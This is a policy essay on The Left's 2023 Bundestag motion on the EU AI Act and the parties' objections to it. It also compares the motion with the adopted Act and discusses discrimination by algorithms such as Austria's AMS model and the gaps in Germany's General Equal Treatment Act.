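The EU AI Act regulates artificial intelligence mainly as a product. It bans a few practices, imposes special requirements on high-risk systems such as hiring software, and imposes few on most other AI. Before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. By June 2023, the member states and the European Parliament had settled their positions for the final negotiations. The Left wanted the Bundestag to tell the German government what to push for in those negotiations.

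### The motion of 2023

Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) made sixteen demands in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* ("Regulating artificial intelligence sustainably and fairly"). Petra Sitte, The Left's other full member of the digital committee, signed first and Domscheit-Berg second. Domscheit-Berg's signature shows that she supported the demands, but the wording may be Sitte's.

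The signatories wanted particularly high standards of transparency, explanation and correction for people at risk of discrimination. Their examples were children, disabled people, older people, migrants without a permanent right of residence, and people on social benefits. The list begins with "such as", so it does not exclude women, but it does not name them either, which makes the motion weak evidence for Domscheit-Berg's argument about gender.

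The most detailed demand was that people affected by a fully or partly automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects should have a right to human review, to an understandable explanation of the procedure and its parameters, and to see the personal data behind the decision. They should also learn under what circumstances the decision would have gone in their favour. This would be unusually useful against discrimination, because a woman just below the AMS algorithm's lower threshold might have learned that a man with the same record would have been above it.

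Sitte and colleagues also wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system before it reached the market. They wanted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, classed as high-risk. They called for a ban without exceptions on biometric identification and categorisation in public spaces, and on emotion recognition anywhere. They also wanted under-represented groups to have a binding say in technical standards, which can determine how a provider has to test for bias.

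That summer, Domscheit-Berg also joined Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues in signing *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*, a set of questions about the government's negotiating line. The government answered that it had voted for the member states' common position in December 2022 while noting room for improvement (Bundestag, 2023).

### The objections

Sitte did most of the speaking. In the first plenary debate, on 6 July 2023, she asked members whether they would take a medicine that nobody had tested or approved. Domscheit-Berg interjected during the SPD's reply, but the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 115. Sitzung* (2023) does not record her words. According to the Bundestag, Sitte also spoke for The Left in the October plenary debate on the Act. She presented the motion to the digital committee on 8 November. The SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP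 and AfD voted against The Left, and the committee recommended rejecting the motion. The legal affairs committee voted the same way that day, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023).

The SPD agreed with a good part of the motion. In the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), SPD speaker Parsa Marvi welcomed the demands for intelligible explanations, labelling, training and wider participation in setting standards. But he found the motion as a whole half-baked, and thought it too early to name and fund a German authority before the Act was final. This was reasonable for the exact budget, but preparation could have started. At a hearing six months later, the AI governance expert Lajla Fetic urged members to set up the supervision that same year. Germany then missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities.

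Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU objected to the demand that all high-risk systems be treated alike. She took it to mean that an application would always fall into the same category, whatever its context. This seems to be a misreading, since Sitte and colleagues asked for equal treatment within the high-risk category and did not say that every use of a program belonged there. Kemmer was on firmer ground with her example, a project in southern Germany that used emotion recognition to help autistic children. A ban without exceptions would have stopped it. (Her party had tabled its own motion, the Bundestag's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), which called for an innovation-friendly law.)

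All five groups opposed classifying every foundation model as high-risk. Tabea Rößner of the Greens supported a register of public-sector AI and a ban on face recognition in public, but said the motion went too far on this central point and wanted something more flexible. Armand Zorn of the SPD had argued in July that the law should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. The same model can draft a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer cannot test it in advance for every firm's hiring process.

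But a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model if it turns out to favour men. Sitte raised this problem in committee, asking when legal responsibility passes from the provider of a model like ChatGPT to its user. She got no direct answer. The Greens are right to object to the blanket label, but the model's developer still needs some duties of its own.

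Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. He argued that if foundation models counted as high-risk, Europe could no longer develop them and the work would move elsewhere. He was right that heavy duties cost money, and they would burden small developers most. Geuter, in an expert statement for the Bundestag, thought companies in high-risk fields would tend to be somewhat more restricted than their global competitors, though he advised caution with such predictions. But a company that moved abroad would still be covered by the Act if it sold in the EU. Funke-Kaiser also overstated his complaint about tighter rules for research centres, since the motion would have ended the research exemption only for systems made available to the public or outside the institutions involved.

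In July, the AfD's speaker Barbara Lenk accused The Left of chasing the "phantom" of algorithmic discrimination and called AI a neutral tool whose effects depend on the user's intentions. The AMS algorithm is a good counterexample, because it subtracted points for being a woman whatever the caseworker intended.

### What the Act requires

Schwartmann and Köhler recount in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* that the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after almost three days of talks. The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly met The Left's demands.

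| Demand of June 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| An authority checks every high-risk system before sale | Providers assess most high-risk uses themselves |
| High-risk status for all foundation models | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
| Human review, explanation, access to data and an account of what would have changed the result | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for most high-risk uses |
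| No biometric identification in public spaces | Ban on live identification for law enforcement, with exceptions; conditions for searches of stored footage |
| No emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| No predictive policing | Ban on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality |

One purpose of the Act, in the text reproduced by Universität Potsdam (2025), is a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. For hiring software and benefit decisions, the provider itself certifies that it has done so, which is the most important difference from the motion on discrimination. The Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between women and men, so a provider with a weak test could pass its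 own system in good faith.

Sitte's comparison with medicines supports an outside check, but the best argument against one is practical. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association told the committee's 2024 hearing that when Germany began to assess digital health applications, the responsible offices were at first hopelessly overloaded and lacked staff and expertise. AI providers also change their products often, and each major change could require another check. An authority could start with the systems that affect people's jobs or benefits, but even this would require many skilled staff.

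The Act requires a separate fundamental-rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems. Before first use, they have to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, although hiring is one of the main areas where women may face biased software.

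The EU database of high-risk AI systems is similarly limited. Providers must register most high-risk systems there, and public authorities must also register their use of them, but private employers do not have to. A job applicant could therefore learn from the database that a hiring tool exists, but not which companies use it. The employer must tell her directly, because the Act requires users of high-risk systems to inform people when AI makes or helps make decisions about them. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

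The Act's right to an explanation is narrower than the one The Left wanted. If a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and seriously affects someone, that person may ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act does not give them a right to learn what would have changed the result. An employer could perhaps comply by naming work experience as the main factor, without mentioning that part-time work had lowered the score.

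The Act addresses an obstacle to bias testing that the motion did not mention. Testing for bias against an ethnic minority requires data on ethnic origin, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use these sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data are not sufficient, but they must strictly limit access to the data and delete them afterwards. Data on sex do not have this special protection, so testing for bias against women is legally easier.

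The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and benefits, which matter most for discrimination, were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 in a package known as the AI omnibus. The Parliament and the member states both backed fixed later dates of 2 December 2027 for these uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The German draft law discussed in the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* makes the Federal Network Agency, which already supervises telecoms and energy networks, the central supervisor.

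The Left opposed the omnibus after Domscheit-Berg had left parliament. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, Lemke and colleagues wanted no loosening of the AI Act and no exceptions for AI in data protection law. Their objection to the delay is understandable, but refusing every change would also block the Commission's proposal to let providers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to look for bias.

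### Domscheit-Berg on face recognition

Domscheit-Berg's own interventions on the Act were mainly about surveillance. A week after the European Parliament passed it, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2024), in the motion *Anonymität erhalten* ("Preserving anonymity"), called it an urgently needed legal basis but criticised its rules on biometric identification. This time she was the first signatory. They demanded a German ban on automated remote biometric identification and on emotion recognition in public spaces, and an EU-wide moratorium on automated remote biometric identification. The ban on emotion recognition was limited to public spaces, so it would probably not have applied to the project with autistic children.

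She and her colleagues argued that the exceptions left hardly anything of the ban. Police needed no authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect's initial identification, and the Act did not define when footage stopped being live. They wrote that, in an extreme case, officers could film a demonstration and identify the participants shortly afterwards. This is a serious gap. But they overstated the exceptions for live identification when they wrote that mere suspicion of a crime was enough. For suspects, the Act restricts live identification to listed serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

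The motion is mainly a case for anonymity, and that case does not depend on showing bias. Non-discrimination appears once, in a list of rights that other organisations considered at risk. Face recognition that makes more mistakes with women and people of colour would add to the harm, but a perfectly accurate system would still let the state identify everyone at a protest.

At the committee's public hearing on 15 May 2024, Domscheit-Berg asked Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch why live and later identification violated people's rights in similar ways. She also asked whether the government had to use its national leeway to honour its coalition agreement. She had time for little more, because The Left had lost its status as a full parliamentary group and received only half the usual speaking time. Vieth-Ditlmann brought up discrimination himself, replying that both kinds of identification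 carried the same risks of intimidation, abuse and discrimination, and that later searches also gave authorities a reason to store footage for longer (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024).

Another witness, Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations, wanted a ban on remote biometric identification by private companies, a single office for complaints and an independent advisory board. The law professor David Roth-Isigkeit thought that the federal government could ban private use at any time, but that banning use by public authorities would be more complicated because the states are responsible for preventing danger. The federal law that Domscheit-Berg wanted would therefore have faced a constitutional difficulty that her motion did not address.

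### Whether the AMS algorithm would count as AI

If the AMS algorithm were an AI system under the Act, it would probably be high-risk, because a public authority used it to help decide who received which support. The AMS would then have had to assess the algorithm's effect on fundamental rights and explain its role to jobseekers. But the model was a logistic regression, a method much older than the current debate about AI.

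The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission excluded basic data processing and simple prediction systems from this definition. It also named linear and logistic regression as examples of established methods in a passage on excluded systems. An authority that uses a model like the AMS's could cite this passage to argue that the Act does not apply.

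The counterargument is quite strong. The passage is about systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, while the developers of the AMS algorithm estimated its numbers from past cases to predict outcomes for new people, which is learning from data in the ordinary sense. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can settle the definition. The text of the Act seems to favour including the model, but the result is uncertain.

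The Commission's first draft would have caused less doubt because it listed statistical approaches among the techniques it covered. Tschech, a member of the German Women Lawyers' Association, observed that the 2021 draft covered various kinds of algorithm beyond AI in the narrow sense. A narrower definition spares firms from treating every spreadsheet as AI, but it is too narrow for a law against discrimination, since a deduction for being female does the same damage in a simple formula as in a neural network. The 2023 motion has the same weakness because it tied the right to an explanation to the Act's definition of AI.

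### The gaps in the AGG

The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) of 2006 applies regardless of how AI is defined. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex is liable whether a manager, a formula or a language model produced the result. The law covers racism and discrimination based on ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. It does not cover discrimination based only on social status or residence status. People on benefits and migrants without permanent residence, two of the groups named in the 2023 motion, would therefore have to show that the treatment was also connected to a protected trait.

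The AGG applies mainly to employment and certain private contracts, including many everyday purchases and private insurance. It binds the state as an employer but gives people little protection against official decisions. If a German job centre used a model like the AMS's, a jobseeker would have to rely mainly on the constitution's equality clause and on social law. A 2020 state law closed much of this gap for Berlin's own authorities but does not bind federal agencies.

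Even where the AGG applies, the burden of proof is a problem. A claimant must first prove facts that suggest discrimination, and only then must the employer show that there was none. The different pass rates for women and men under the part-time filter described earlier would be good initial evidence, but rejected applicants usually receive only a letter and don't see the employer's figures. The European Court of Justice held in 2012 that an applicant has no general right to learn whom the employer hired instead, though a complete refusal to give information can count against the employer.

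A rule could require an employer to disclose the pass rates for women and men once someone complains, and shift the burden of proof to the employer if it refuses. This would protect most trade secrets, because the applicant would not need to see the code. A broader rule that presumed discrimination whenever a firm uses software would be unfair, since many such systems may be harmless.

The AGG also doesn't give anti-discrimination associations a general right to sue in their own name. They may support a claimant in court, and a works council or trade union can take action against an employer's gross violations, but otherwise someone affected has to bring the case. Few people will risk a lawsuit over one rejected application, even though a faulty program may reject thousands. With such a right, an association could send matched applications to the same system and bring a single case. German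 consumer associations already sue over unfair contract terms, so there is a precedent in German law, though employers may fear a flood of lawsuits.

Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, an early critic of the AMS algorithm, and Emanuel Towfigh examined these problems in *Automatisch benachteiligt* ("Automatically disadvantaged", 2023), a legal opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. It proposed that the AGG should expressly cover automated decisions and that operators should have to disclose information about their data and how their systems work. It also recommended an easier burden of proof, powers of investigation for the agency and a right for associations to sue. AlgorithmWatch has also campaigned for AGG reform. Neither the 2023 motion nor Domscheit-Berg's 2024 motion on face recognition asks for any change to the AGG, although a right to an explanation would make the law easier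 to use.

The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to close gaps in the AGG but broke up in 2024 without doing so. Two EU directives of 2024 gave Germany until 19 June 2026 to strengthen its equality bodies, including their powers to act in court. They do not require Germany to extend the AGG to official decisions or to let private associations sue on their own account. A reform that did only what the directives require would help the Anti-Discrimination Agency, but the AGG would still largely not cover a jobseeker's complaint about a job centre's software.
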